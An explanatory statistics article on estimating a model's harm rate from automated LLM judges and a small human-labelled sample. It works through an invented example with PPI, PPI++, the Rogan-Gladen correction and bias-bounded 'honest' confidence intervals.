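# Bounding the bias of automated safety judges with worst-case sensitivity analysis

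## Two measurements of the same harm rate

The result of an AI safety evaluation is often a single percentage, the share of a model's answers to a set of prompts that are harmful. Having people read and label the answers is slow and expensive, so evaluators pass most of the work to a *judge*, an automated system, usually another language model, that labels each answer harmful or safe. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) describes the common arrangement, in which people label a small subset of the answers and the judge labels a much larger set. This gives the evaluator two estimates of the same harm rate. The human estimate is right on average but imprecise, because it rests on few answers. The judge's estimate is precise, but it may be off by an unknown amount because the judge's mistakes need not cancel out.

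Sensitivity analysis is a way to reason about an unknown error like this one. The analyst assumes an upper limit on the error, works out what the data support in the worst case under that limit, and repeats the calculation with other limits to see where the conclusion changes. In a famous early example from 1959, the statistician Jerome Cornfield and colleagues calculated how strong a hidden cause would have to be to explain away the link between smoking and lung cancer. For an automated judge, the analysis shows how wrong the judge would have to be before a claim about a model's safety no longer held.

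### The human sample

Suppose an evaluator wants to know how often a model gives harmful answers to a stream of prompts. The target population is all the answers the model would give to those prompts. The *true harm rate*, τ, is the share of that population that human reviewers would label harmful if they made no mistakes. The evaluator cannot have every answer labelled, so they draw a *random sample* of 400, with each answer equally likely to be chosen. Reviewers find 20 of them harmful, so the *human-only estimate*, τ̂₀, is 20/400, or 5.0%. This example is invented and does not come from a published study.

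Another draw of 400 answers would have turned up a slightly different number, perhaps 17 or 26, with nothing changed but luck. The *standard error* measures how large this luck typically is: roughly, how far the result of such a sample tends to land from the true rate. For a share p found in n answers, the formula is

standard error = √( p(1 − p) / n ).

The term p(1 − p) measures how much individual answers vary. It is zero when every answer is safe and largest when half are harmful. Dividing by n accounts for chance variation averaging out in a larger sample. The standard error of the human-only estimate, σ₀, is therefore √(0.05 × 0.95 / 400) = 0.0109, or 1.09 percentage points. Because of the square root, halving the standard error requires four times as many labels, 1,600 instead of 400.

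The estimate lands within 1.96 standard errors of the true rate in about 95 samples out of 100. The range that extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of 5.0%, from 2.9% to 7.1%, is therefore called a 95% *confidence interval*. The 95% describes the procedure, not this one range. If many evaluators each drew their own sample and built an interval this way, about 95 in 100 of those intervals would contain the true rate. That long-run proportion is the interval's *coverage*. Here, 95% coverage requires a wide interval, with a top end about two and a half times its bottom end.

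### The judge's labels

The evaluator also runs the judge on the same 400 answers, which shows where it agrees with the reviewers.

| | Judge flags as harmful | Judge labels safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans say harmful | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Humans say safe | 2 | 378 | 380 |
| Total | 14 | 386 | 400 |

The judge then labels another 40,000 answers from the same model and prompts, none of which a person has read, and flags 1,400 of them. The *judge-only estimate*, τ̂₁, is the uncorrected share of flagged answers, 3.5%. Its standard error, σ₁, is √(0.035 × 0.965 / 40,000), or 0.092 percentage points, by the same formula as before, and the 95% interval runs from 3.3% to 3.7%.

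Statisticians compare the precision of the two estimates by their variances, the squares of their standard errors. The *variance ratio*, γ (gamma), is σ₀² divided by σ₁², or about 141 in this example. An evaluator would want to use the judge-only estimate because reviewers would have to label about 56,000 answers to match its precision.

The narrow interval excludes 5%. If a company's release rule set its limit anywhere between 3.7% and 5%, the model would pass on the judge's figure and fail on the human one. The judge missed 8 of the 20 harmful answers in the table and raised only 2 false alarms, which suggests that its figure is too low. The human interval does contain 3.5%, however, so the reviewers' 5.0% could be too high by chance and the judge's number could be right.

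### Judge bias

An estimate has a *bias* when its average over many repetitions differs from the quantity it is meant to measure. *Judge bias*, Δ (delta), is the judge's expected flag rate minus the true harm rate, so it is negative when the judge under-reports harm. Two error rates produce it. The *false negative rate* is the share of harmful answers the judge misses, 8 out of 20 or 40% in the sample. The *false positive rate* is the share of safe answers it flags, 2 out of 380 or about 0.5%. Missed harm pulls the flag rate down, false alarms push it up, and the bias is the difference:

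Δ = (1 − τ) × false positive rate − τ × false negative rate.

With a true harm rate of 5% and the error rates from the table, the bias is 0.5 − 2.0 = −1.5 percentage points.

A judge with fixed error rates can therefore be biased in either direction, and both the direction and the size of the bias depend on how common harm is. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) considers a judge that accepts 30% of incorrect answers and rejects 10% of correct ones. Its raw score overstates a model's accuracy when the true accuracy is below 75% and understates it above that point. In the harm example, the crossing point is a true harm rate of about 1.3%. On a much safer model, with a true rate of 0.2%, the same judge with the same error rates would flag about 0.65% of answers, more than three times the true rate.

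Standard errors do not measure the judge's bias. The judge-only interval has 95% coverage of the judge's expected flag rate, which is a different quantity from the true harm rate. A bias of one judge standard error, 0.092 points, reduces the interval's coverage of the true harm rate from 95% to 83%, and a bias twice as large reduces it to 48%. With a bias of −1.5 points, about sixteen judge standard errors, the interval almost never contains the true rate.

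Labelling more answers with the judge makes matters worse in one respect, because the interval shrinks around the wrong value. *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake*, by Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, found the same problem in estimates of how many American adults had received a first COVID-19 vaccine dose in the first months of 2021. One survey collected about 250,000 responses a week and another about 75,000. Both reported tiny margins of error and overestimated uptake, while a survey of about 1,000 people estimated it well. The bias there came from who answered the survey, whereas a judge's bias comes from how it labels, but in both cases a larger sample reduces random error without reducing bias.

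### Bias measured against the human standard error

Whether a bias of 1.5 points is large depends on how precisely the evaluator could have estimated the harm rate without the judge. *Relative bias* is the judge bias divided by σ₀, the standard error of the human-only estimate. In the example, it is −1.5 / 1.09, or about −1.4.

Mean squared error, a common measure of an estimate's quality, is the average squared distance from the truth, which equals the squared bias plus the variance. The human-only estimate has zero bias, so its mean squared error is 1.09², or about 1.19 (in squared percentage points). For the judge-only estimate it is Δ² plus a variance of less than 0.01. The two are equal when the bias is about 1.09 points in either direction, which makes the relative bias almost exactly 1 in size. When the bias is smaller than that in size, an evaluator who had to pick one estimate would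 do better, on average, with the judge. At a bias of −1.5 points, the judge's mean squared error is 2.26, nearly twice the human one.

Economists are familiar with this tradeoff between precision and possible bias. *Adapting to Misspecification* (Armstrong, Kline and Sun, 2023) illustrates it with two published estimates of how much an additional newspaper raises voter turnout in American counties. One estimate is 0.26 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.09, but it rests on an assumption that may be false. The other drops the assumption and is 0.43, with a standard error of 0.14. Its variance is about 2.4 times as large. For the evaluator with a judge, the ratio is 141, so the potential gain in precision is much larger, and the evaluator has correspondingly more reason to worry about the possible bias.

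Dividing by σ₀ makes the relative bias depend on the size of the human sample. If the evaluator quadruples that sample to 1,600 answers, σ₀ halves and the relative bias doubles to about −2.8, although the judge has not changed. A statement that the relative bias is at most 1 therefore means little without the size of the human sample.

### Estimating the bias, or assuming a limit on it

One of an evaluator's two options is to estimate the judge's bias from human labels and remove it. In the 400 answers that both people and the judge labelled, the judge had 8 misses and 2 false alarms, so it flagged 6 too few answers, a bias of −1.5 points. Adding 1.5 points to the judge's 3.5% gives 5.0% again. It is less clear how much of the judge's precision the corrected estimate keeps, because the correction is based on ten disagreements. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy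 LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, distinguish corrections based on the judge's error rates, the kind Lee and colleagues use, from *prediction-powered inference*, which adjusts the judge's average by its mean error on human-labelled items. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) asks evaluators to state whether a result is raw or corrected, and to justify any reuse of one model's error measurements for another model.

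The other way is to assume a limit on the bias and accept whatever uncertainty the limit leaves. This approach comes from work on combining biased and unbiased estimates, where the standard example is from medicine. A randomised trial assigns a treatment by chance, so it gives an unbiased estimate of the effect, but trials are expensive and often small. Hospital records cover many more patients, but doctors chose who got the treatment, so the treated patients may have been sicker to begin with. *Causal inference methods for combining randomized trials and observational studies* (Colnet, Mayer and colleagues, 2020) reviews the methods for using both, with the example of a drug for head injuries that has both trial and registry data. In our case, the human sample corresponds to the trial and the judge's 40,000 labels correspond to the registry.

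Armstrong and colleagues trace the theory to Hodges and Lehmann in 1952 and to two papers by Peter Bickel in 1983 and 1984, one of them subtitled "small biases can be worthwhile". They argue that an analyst who knows a bound on the bias of the precise estimate should pull the noisy estimate towards the precise one, by an amount that depends on the bound. The error can be very large if the analyst guesses the bound too low.

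Bickel is also an author of the version that fits the judge problem most directly. Lin, Bickel and Ding (2026), in *Introducing the b-value*, start from an unbiased estimate with standard error σ₀ and an independent, possibly biased one with standard error σ₁, both following the normal bell curve. They treat the standard errors as known and the bias Δ as unknown. The running example meets the independence condition because the 40,000 answers do not include the 400, and the bell curve is a large-sample approximation that suits most averages. The analyst then chooses a *bias bound*, b, and assumes that the relative bias is no larger than b in either direction:

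|Δ / σ₀| ≤ b.

For each bound b, Lin and colleagues construct an interval that keeps its stated coverage for every bias within that bound. The interval widens as b grows, and the b-value is the bound at which the interval stops supporting the conclusion. The method does not supply a value for b. In the example, a bound of 1 would allow the judge to be off by up to 1.09 points, but it fell short by 1.5 points on the 400 shared answers. A bound of 2 would allow up to 2.18 points.

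Some recent work on language models also bounds a judge's error rates, but not its bias as a whole. Shen and colleagues restrict the error rates to ranges computed from the human-labelled answers, and *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) uses limits on the error rates to bound how common the labelled property is. Lin and colleagues' data concern schooling and earnings in the United States, and no published study appears to have applied the b-value to an AI judge. Any interval calculated with Lin and colleagues' formulas for the invented harm data is therefore new.

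## Correcting the judge with human labels and no assumed bound

A random human-labelled sample gives a valid estimate of the harm rate however bad the judge is, but a precise estimate takes many labels. The 400 labels in the running example give a 95% interval from 2.9% to 7.1%. An evaluator using human labels alone would need about 1,825 of them to estimate the rate to within one percentage point.

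The judge has labelled the same 400 answers as the humans, so the evaluator can see where the judge goes wrong and correct its estimate from the other 40,000. The usual corrections need no assumption about the size of the judge's bias. They work if the human sample is random, comes from the target population and has correct labels, all of which the human-only estimate already requires. A bias bound is an extra assumption, so to justify it, the bound has to improve on both the corrected estimates and the human-only one.

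### Prediction-powered inference

*Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method of the same name (PPI) for scientists who have a few trusted measurements and many machine predictions, such as predicted protein structures. To apply it to a judge, the evaluator measures the judge's bias on the human-labelled answers and subtracts it from the judge's flag rate on the unlabelled ones.

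Let H be 1 for an answer that reviewers call harmful and 0 for one they call safe, and let J be 1 or 0 in the same way for the judge. With n human-labelled answers and N others,

PPI estimate = average of J over the N other answers − average of (J − H) over the n labelled answers.

In the example this is 3.5 − (−1.5), or 5.0%.

The estimate is unbiased for any judge. The judge's expected flag rate is the true harm rate plus the judge bias, τ + Δ, and the expected average of J − H is Δ, so subtracting the second from the first leaves τ. The labelled and unlabelled answers must come from the same population, because otherwise the judge's bias can differ between the two groups.

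The two averages use different answers, so their errors are independent and their variances add:

variance of PPI = Var(J)/N + Var(J − H)/n.

The first term is only 0.008 squared percentage points, because N is 40,000. The second is 0.619. Their sum gives a standard error of 0.79 points, compared with 1.09 for the human-only estimate, whose variance is Var(H)/n. PPI does better here because J − H varies less than H. Of the 400 answers, J − H is nonzero for 10 and H is nonzero for 20.

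A poor judge makes PPI less precise than human labels alone. When N is very large, this happens if Var(J) is more than twice the covariance of H and J (*Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*, 2026). The covariance measures how much the two labels vary together. Suppose the judge still missed 40% of harmful answers but flagged 5% of safe ones instead of 0.5%. PPI's standard error would then be 1.30 points, higher than with human labels alone.

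### Choosing the judge's weight

Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, solve this problem with a weight, λ (lambda), that controls how much the judge contributes:

PPI++ estimate = average of H over the n labelled answers + λ × (average of J over the N other answers − average of J over the n labelled answers).

A weight of 1 gives plain PPI, and a weight of 0 gives the human-only estimate.

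The term in brackets adjusts for chance differences between the 400 answers and the 40,000. Suppose the judge had flagged 3.0% of the 40,000 answers and 3.5% of the 400. The 400 would then probably contain somewhat more harmful answers than a typical sample, so the human figure of 5.0% would be somewhat too high. PPI++ would lower it by λ times the half-point difference. The two judge averages have the same expected value, so any value of λ fixed in advance leaves the estimate unbiased.

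What changes with the weight is the variance:

variance of PPI++ = Var(H)/n + λ² × Var(J) × (1/n + 1/N) − 2λ × Cov(H, J)/n.

The middle term is the noise that the judge's labels bring in, and the last term is the noise they remove. The expression is a quadratic in λ, and its lowest point is at

λ* = Cov(H, J) / ((1 + n/N) × Var(J)).

For 0/1 labels, the covariance is the share of answers that the human and the judge both call harmful, minus the product of the shares that each calls harmful. Here the covariance is 0.030 − 0.050 × 0.035 = 0.02825, and Var(J) is 0.035 × 0.965 = 0.0338, so the best weight is 0.83.

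Chen and colleagues show that when the labels are binary, this weight is close to the difference between the harmful share of flagged answers and that of unflagged answers. Reviewers called 12 of the 14 flagged answers harmful (86%) and 8 of the 386 unflagged ones (2%), so a sample with one more flagged answer should contain about 0.84 more harmful answers on average. The best weight is 1% smaller than this difference because the judge has labelled only 40,000 answers.

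Putting the best weight back into the variance gives

variance of PPI++ = (Var(H)/n) × (1 − ρ² / (1 + n/N)),

where ρ (rho) is the correlation between the human and judge labels, the covariance divided by the square root of Var(H) × Var(J). In the example ρ is about 0.71 and ρ² is about 0.50. The standard error falls to 0.78 points (0.77 with unlimited judge labels), and the 95% interval runs from 3.5% to 6.5%. To reach one point in either direction, the evaluator would need about 940 human labels instead of 1,825.

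With the noisier judge that flags 5% of safe answers, the best weight drops to 0.36 and the standard error is 0.98 points, still slightly lower than with human labels alone. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that in large samples the tuned estimate is never less precise than the human-only one. The guarantee holds only for large samples because the evaluator has to estimate the weight from the same labels, which makes the tuned estimate only approximately unbiased.

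Divekar (2026), in *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference*, applied the method to search ranking, measuring how many of the top four results for a shopping query were relevant. The evaluation combined human labels for 30 queries with judgments by the language model Claude 3 Sonnet on 60,000. Adding the model's judgments reduced the standard error from 4.45 to 3.50, about as much as 60% more human labels would. Using 3,000 judged queries instead of 60,000 gave nearly the same standard error. Similarly, in the harm example, using 4,000 judge labels instead of 40,000 would raise the standard error only from 0.78 to 0.81 points.

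### The Rogan-Gladen correction

An older correction works with the judge's two error rates. Rogan and Gladen published it in 1978 for estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test, and Lee and colleagues recommend it for language-model judges. It starts from the fact that the judge's flags are a mixture of caught harm and false alarms:

flag rate = τ × (1 − false negative rate) + (1 − τ) × false positive rate.

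Solving for τ gives

τ = (flag rate − false positive rate) / (1 − false negative rate − false positive rate).

The evaluator takes the flag rate from the 40,000 answers and the error rates from the 400. In the example, the corrected rate is (0.035 − 0.0053) / (1 − 0.40 − 0.0053), which is again 5.0%.

The denominator, 0.595, is the gap between the judge's flag rates on harmful and safe answers. A perfect judge has a gap of 1, and a judge that flags at random has a gap of 0. Division by a small gap magnifies every error in the numerator, as the variance formula that Lee and colleagues use makes explicit. Write f for the flag rate, FNR and FPR for the false negative and false positive rates, and n₁ and n₀ for the numbers of harmful and safe answers in the human sample. Then

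variance = [ f(1 − f)/N + (1 − τ)² × FPR(1 − FPR)/n₀ + τ² × FNR(1 − FNR)/n₁ ] / (1 − FNR − FPR)².

The three terms in the numerator are 0.008, 0.124 and 0.300 squared percentage points. The largest comes from the false negative rate, because the evaluator estimates it from only 20 harmful answers, which leaves the 40% figure uncertain by about 11 points either way. Dividing the sum by 0.595² gives a variance of 1.22 and a standard error of 1.11 points, slightly larger than that of the human-only estimate.

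| Estimate | Harm rate | Standard error (points) | 95% interval | Equivalent number of human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-only | 5.0% | 1.09 | 2.9–7.1% | 400 |
| Rogan-Gladen | 5.0% | 1.11 | 2.8–7.2% | 388 |
| PPI | 5.0% | 0.79 | 3.4–6.6% | 757 |
| PPI++ | 5.0% | 0.78 | 3.5–6.5% | 788 |

All four estimates agree only because the judge happened to flag 3.5% of the answers in both sets. If it had flagged 3.0% of the 40,000, the human-only estimate would still be 5.0%, but PPI would give 4.5%, PPI++ with the same weight 4.6% and Rogan-Gladen 4.2%.

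### How many labels a judge can save

Once the judge has labelled a very large number of answers, the variance of PPI++ is the human-only variance times 1 − ρ². The judge therefore multiplies the effective number of human labels by at most

1 / (1 − ρ²).

In the example, the limit is 1.99, and 40,000 judge labels achieve 1.97. More judge labels would barely help, because the remaining uncertainty is about how the judge's labels relate to the reviewers'. Only more human labels or a better judge can reduce it. A judge that missed 2 of the 20 harmful answers instead of 8, with the same 2 false alarms, would have a correlation of 0.89 with the reviewers' labels and multiply the effective number of human labels by about 5.

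Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025), in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, proved that no unbiased estimate from the same binary labels can do better than PPI++ with its best weight. They also showed that when the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, the squared correlation ρ² is at most one half, so using the judge can at best halve the number of human labels needed for a given precision.

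The theorem's factor-of-two limit holds when the judge's agreement rate is at least 50% and no higher than the model's score. The agreement rate is the share of answers on which the judge and the reviewers give the same label. In a safety evaluation, the model's score is the share of its answers that are safe.

In a safety evaluation, a judge is "no more accurate than the model" if it agrees with reviewers no more often than the model is safe, which has little to do with which system is more capable. A rule that called every answer safe would agree with reviewers exactly that often, so the theorem covers any judge that does no better than this useless rule. The judge in the example agrees on 390 of 400 answers, or 97.5%, and the model is safe 95% of the time, so the theorem does not apply. Dorner and colleagues also prove a more general result, in which the limit is 2/ε if the judge makes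 ε times as many mistakes as the model. Here the judge errs on 2.5% of answers and the model on 5%, so ε is one half and the limit is 4. The actual factor is only half that, mainly because the judge misses so much of the harm.

A judge helps less when the model is safer. If a model gives harmful answers 0.2% of the time, the same judge, with the same error rates, agrees with reviewers on 99.4% of answers. That is below the 99.8% of answers that are safe, so the theorem applies. The squared correlation is about 0.11, and using the judge is equivalent to having 12% more human labels.

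Dorner and colleagues show that an unbiased judge can agree with human reviewers at any rate from 50% to just below 100% and still not reduce the number of human labels needed. If 5% of answers are harmful and a judge flags 5% at random, its flag rate matches the prevalence on average and it agrees with reviewers 90.5% of the time, but its labels contain no information about which answers are harmful. The agreement rate also doesn't determine the judge's bias. An agreement rate of 97.5% is compatible with a bias of 2.5 points in either direction, depending on whether the mistakes are all misses or all false alarms.

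The same paper calculated the limit on how many human labels judges can save on real benchmarks, using models from 2023 and 2024. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, with GPT-4, Claude Sonnet and Llama 3 70B as judges, the savings factor stayed below 2 except when strong judges graded the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 chose between pairs of chatbot answers, it stayed below 2 for all six models. Using the judge's probabilities instead of yes-or-no labels raised the factor, but not above 2 for the strongest models. These judges are old, but the theorem still applies to a better judge if the evaluated models have improved as much.

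The result does not apply in several cases. It assumes that the evaluator draws the human sample at random, and Dorner and colleagues make explicit in a revised version that earlier results must not influence which answers people label next. An evaluator who divides prompts into groups and samples some more heavily might do somewhat better, although in the paper's experiments grouping rarely gave more than a factor of two for leading models. A specialised judge may also be much better at recognising harmful answers than the model is at avoiding them. The theorem covers only unbiased estimates, so an evaluator who accepts some bias can get a more precise estimate.

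### Which correction to use

Chen and colleagues favour PPI++, and Lee and colleagues favour Rogan-Gladen. The mathematics in both papers can be right because the papers make different assumptions about where the human labels come from.

Chen and colleagues assume that the labels are a random subset of the answers under evaluation. They prove that in large samples the variance of plain PPI is then never higher than that of Rogan-Gladen, with equality only for a perfect judge. PPI++ with its best weight matches the smallest variance that any standard large-sample method can reach. So does unconstrained maximum likelihood, which fits the harm rate and both error rates together. (Shen and colleagues add limits on the error rates to that fit.)

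They tested this in simulations of 2,000 items each. Humans labeled 1%, 5% or 10% of the items, true rates ranged from 10% to 90%, and the judges were right 60% to 80% of the time on each class. PPI++ intervals were typically 35–55% narrower than plain PPI's. When the judge was right only 60% of the time on both classes, Rogan-Gladen's intervals were about ten times as wide as those of PPI++.

The pattern was the same on real votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose the better of two models' answers. Chen and colleagues took 414 to 494 comparisons between Claude Opus 4 and each of three rivals, had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 judge them, and repeatedly drew a random 10% as the human-labeled sample. The 90% intervals for the win rate were 0.27–0.30 wide with PPI++, 0.35–0.44 with plain PPI and 0.76–0.96 with Rogan-Gladen. The Rogan-Gladen intervals are too wide to be useful, since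 a win rate must lie between 0 and 1.

This was a hard test for Rogan-Gladen because the judges were poor. The correction divides by the gap between a judge's flag rates on the two classes, which was between 0.14 and 0.46 here, compared with 0.595 in the harm example. PPI++ also seems to have gained nothing from the judges, since the usual formula for 41 to 49 human votes alone gives a 90% interval about 0.25 wide. Its advantage over Rogan-Gladen was that it gave bad judges little weight. As *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* explains, PPI++ relies more on the human labels as the judge becomes uninformative, whereas Rogan-Gladen divides by a number close to zero.

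Lee and colleagues recognise that their correction can have a higher variance, and they work out when it does better than human labels alone. To meet their condition, a judge that is equally accurate on both classes must be at least 85% accurate when the true rate is 50%, the most favourable case for the correction, and about 96% accurate when the harm rate is 5%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena comparisons met the condition, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

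Rogan-Gladen is imprecise in this setting because it uses the 400 labels to learn how the judge behaves on harmful and safe answers, but makes no direct use of the fact that 5% of the 400 were harmful, which is all the human-only estimate uses. In large samples the errors of the two estimates are independent, and Chen and colleagues' variance formula for maximum likelihood implies that the precision-weighted average of the estimates is as precise as PPI++. In the example the weights are 51% on the human-only estimate and 49% on Rogan-Gladen. If the judge had flagged 3.0% of the 40,000 answers, averaging 5.0% and 4.2% with these weights would give 4.6%, the same as PPI++.

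The harm rate in the labelled sample is useful only if it matches the rate in the new data. Lee and colleagues consider an evaluator who pays for human labels once and reuses them for new batches of answers. The prevalence of the labelled property may change from batch to batch while the judge and its instructions stay the same. In their simulation, the judge's error rates were fixed, the true accuracy in the new data was 50%, and the accuracy in the human-labelled data ranged from 25% to 75%. Rogan-Gladen remained unbiased throughout, but PPI was biased whenever the two accuracies differed.

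The harm example shows how large the error can be. Suppose the developer releases a safer model with a true harm rate of 1%, and the judge's error rates do not change. The judge would flag about 1.1% of the new model's answers. An evaluator who corrected that figure with the old 400 labels would get 2.6% from PPI and 3.0% from PPI++ with the old weight, while Rogan-Gladen would give the correct 1.0%.

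It also lets the evaluator choose how many harmful and safe answers to label, which Lee and colleagues use to shorten the interval. With 100 harmful and 300 safe answers instead of 20 and 380, Rogan-Gladen's standard error in the example would fall from 1.11 to 0.80 points, almost as low as PPI++'s. But harmful answers are hard to find. At a rate of 5%, reviewers would have to read about 2,000 answers to find 100, and harmful answers from another source help only if the judge misses them at the same rate.

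*Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) supports both sides with a separate comparison. Its method uses human labels to estimate what each judge score means, so, like PPI, it depends on the mix of good and bad answers in the labelled data. When the labelled and new data had the same mix, the method's typical error was 0.009, against 0.032 for Rogan-Gladen. Changing the share of positive labels in the human sample to 30% or 70% biased the method by up to 0.14 in one direction or the other, while Rogan-Gladen's bias stayed below 0.007 on average.

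An evaluator who has human labels for a fresh random sample of the answers under evaluation should use PPI++. Chen and colleagues leave changes in prevalence to future work, and the summary that accompanies their paper calls calibration on human labels "often, though not always, more reliable". Rogan-Gladen is the better choice when the prevalence of harm has changed but the judge's error rates have not. Lee and colleagues justify assuming stable error rates on the grounds that the evaluator uses the same judge and instructions, but the rates may still change if a new model produces harm that is harder to recognise. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) shows that correcting the judge's results for a new version of a system with the previous version's error rates can make close comparisons worse.

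### What a bias bound can add

An evaluator who has human labels for a random sample of the target population does not need to assume a bound on the judge's bias. PPI++ already gives a valid interval from 3.5% to 6.5%, and the only reason to assume a bound is to shorten that interval. A bound can do so because it adds information that the labels do not contain, and the label-saving limit applies only to unbiased estimates.

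As a rough calculation, suppose the evaluator assumes that the judge's bias is at most B points in either direction and widens the judge-only interval by B on each side. The widened interval extends B + 0.18 points either way from 3.5%. The PPI++ interval extends 1.52 points either way from 5.0%, so assuming the bound gives a shorter interval only if B is below about 1.3 points, a relative bias of 1.2. On the 400 shared answers, the judge's estimated shortfall is 1.5 points, with a standard error of 0.79. A bound of 1.3 points is compatible with that estimate, but the evaluator would need some other reason to believe it.

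When the human labels come from another population, such as an earlier model's answers, the evaluator must make an assumption about the judge. PPI is valid only if the judge's bias is the same in both populations, and Rogan-Gladen only if both error rates are. If the error rates on the new model could be anything, a flag rate of 3.5% would be compatible with every harm rate from 0% to 100%. Instead of assuming that these errors are unchanged, the evaluator can use a bias bound, which sets a stated limit on how wrong the judge may be.

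## Building a confidence interval for an assumed bias bound

After assuming a limit on the judge's bias, an evaluator uses it to build a confidence interval for the harm rate. A 95% interval is *honest* if it contains the true rate in at least 95% of samples for every bias within the limit.

Lin and colleagues derive honest intervals for three ways of combining the human and judge estimates. The simplest is the *precision-weighted estimate*, an average that weights each estimate in inverse proportion to its variance. They do not recommend it in practice, because a badly biased judge can move it arbitrarily far from the truth. But its interval can be derived in a few lines of algebra, and the same reasoning applies to better estimates. The harm-rate figures below are new calculations using Lin and colleagues' formulas.

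### The error of the combined estimate

Written with the variance ratio γ,

precision-weighted estimate = (τ̂₀ + γ × τ̂₁) / (1 + γ).

In the example, γ is about 141, so the human-only estimate of 5.0% gets 0.7% of the weight and the judge's estimate of 3.5% gets 99.3%. The combined estimate is 3.51%. These weights would minimize the variance if the judge were unbiased. They don't account for bias, so the interval has to be wide enough to allow for it.

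The human-only estimate has no bias, and the judge's bias is Δ. The bias of the average is therefore the judge's bias times the judge's weight:

bias = γΔ / (1 + γ).

The two estimates come from different answers and are independent, so the variance of the average is (σ₀² + γ²σ₁²) / (1 + γ)². By the definition of γ, σ₁² equals σ₀²/γ. Substituting this reduces the expression to σ₀² / (1 + γ), and so

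standard error = σ₀ / √(1 + γ).

That is 1.09 / 11.9, or 0.092 points, almost exactly the standard error of the judge alone. The human labels removed less than 1% of the judge's bias.

Coverage depends on how large the bias is compared with the standard error. Dividing one by the other gives (Δ/σ₀) × γ/√(1 + γ). If the relative bias is at most b, this ratio is at most

m = bγ / √(1 + γ).

In the example, m is 11.8 times b, so a judge bias of one human standard error would put the combined estimate nearly 12 of its own standard errors from the true rate.

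### The critical value

Suppose the interval extends L standard errors on either side of the estimate. It contains the true rate when the estimate's error, counted in standard errors, lies between −L and L. That error follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on the actual bias t, also counted in standard errors. The coverage is therefore

Φ(L − t) − Φ(−L − t),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x.

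When t is zero, the bell curve is centered in the window from −L to L. As t grows, the curve shifts to the right, and more probability leaves the window at the right edge than enters at the left, because the right edge is closer to the peak. Coverage therefore falls steadily as the bias grows, and by symmetry it also falls as the bias becomes more negative. Coverage within the bound is lowest at its edges, where t is m or −m, so an interval with 95% coverage there has at least 95% coverage everywhere else inside the bound.

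So L must be the value that the absolute size of the error stays below 95% of the time when the bias is m. In symbols, L is the 95% quantile of |N(m, 1)|, the absolute value of a normal variable with mean m and standard deviation 1, which statisticians call a folded normal. The honest interval is

precision-weighted estimate ± L × σ₀ / √(1 + γ).

With no bias, L is the usual 1.96. A table in *Simple and Honest Confidence Intervals in Nonparametric Regression* (Armstrong and Kolesár, 2016) gives 2.18 for m = 0.5, 2.65 for m = 1 and 3.65 for m = 2. From about m = 1 upwards, L is very nearly m + 1.645. The 1.645 replaces 1.96 because of how the 5% of misses is divided. An unbiased estimate misses 2.5% of the time on each side, but an estimate with a large upward bias almost never misses on the low side, so the whole 5% can fall on the high side. A standard normal variable exceeds 1.645 in 5%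 of draws.

Statisticians trace this kind of interval to Donoho (1994), in *Statistical Estimation and Optimal Recovery*. Armstrong and Kolesár (2015), in *Optimal inference in a class of regression models*, brought it into econometrics. They estimated the height of a curve at one point, such as the poverty rate above which a county qualified for help, from data on either side of it. The curve may bend between the data and the point, which can bias the estimate, so the analyst assumes a limit on the bending. An evaluator can use an assumed limit on the judge's bias in the same way.

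Two papers use the idea in other settings. *Bias-aware meta-analysis* (Zou and Ding, 2026) averages the results of several studies in the usual way, keeps the usual standard error, and changes only the critical value. *Aggregating treatment effects across multiple outcomes* (Lau, 2026) applies the idea where every estimate may be biased and there is no equivalent of the human-only estimate.

### Intervals for the harm example

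The table gives the honest interval at several bounds. For comparison, the human-only interval extends 2.14 points either way and the PPI++ interval 1.52.

| Bias bound b | Bound in points | m | Critical value L | Half-length (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.96 | 0.18 | 3.3–3.7% |
| 0.5 | 0.54 | 5.9 | 7.55 | 0.69 | 2.8–4.2% |
| 1 | 1.09 | 11.8 | 13.46 | 1.23 | 2.3–4.7% |
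| 1.5 | 1.63 | 17.7 | 19.37 | 1.77 | 1.7–5.3% |
| 2 | 2.18 | 23.6 | 25.28 | 2.31 | 1.2–5.8% |

Most of the interval's width comes from the assumed bias bound. At b = 1, the allowance for bias accounts for 1.08 of the 1.23 points and random error for 0.15. Even with unlimited judge labels, the interval would extend 1.09 points either way, which is the bias bound.

The human labels have almost no influence on where the interval lies. At b = 1 it runs from 2.3% to 4.7%, which excludes the 5.0% rate that the reviewers found. The two results are compatible, since a true rate of 4.5% could easily produce 20 harmful answers in 400. But an evaluator who reports this interval is relying on the bound to conclude that the rate of harm in the reviewers' sample was higher than the true rate.

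Coverage falls quickly once the judge's bias exceeds the assumed bound. Suppose the evaluator assumes b = 1, which allows for a bias of up to 1.09 points. Coverage is 95% if the judge's bias is exactly 1.09 points, about 50% if it is 1.24, and 0.3% if it is 1.5, the shortfall on the 400 shared answers. Coverage falls this fast because the judge's random error is tiny, so the interval extends only slightly beyond the allowed bias.

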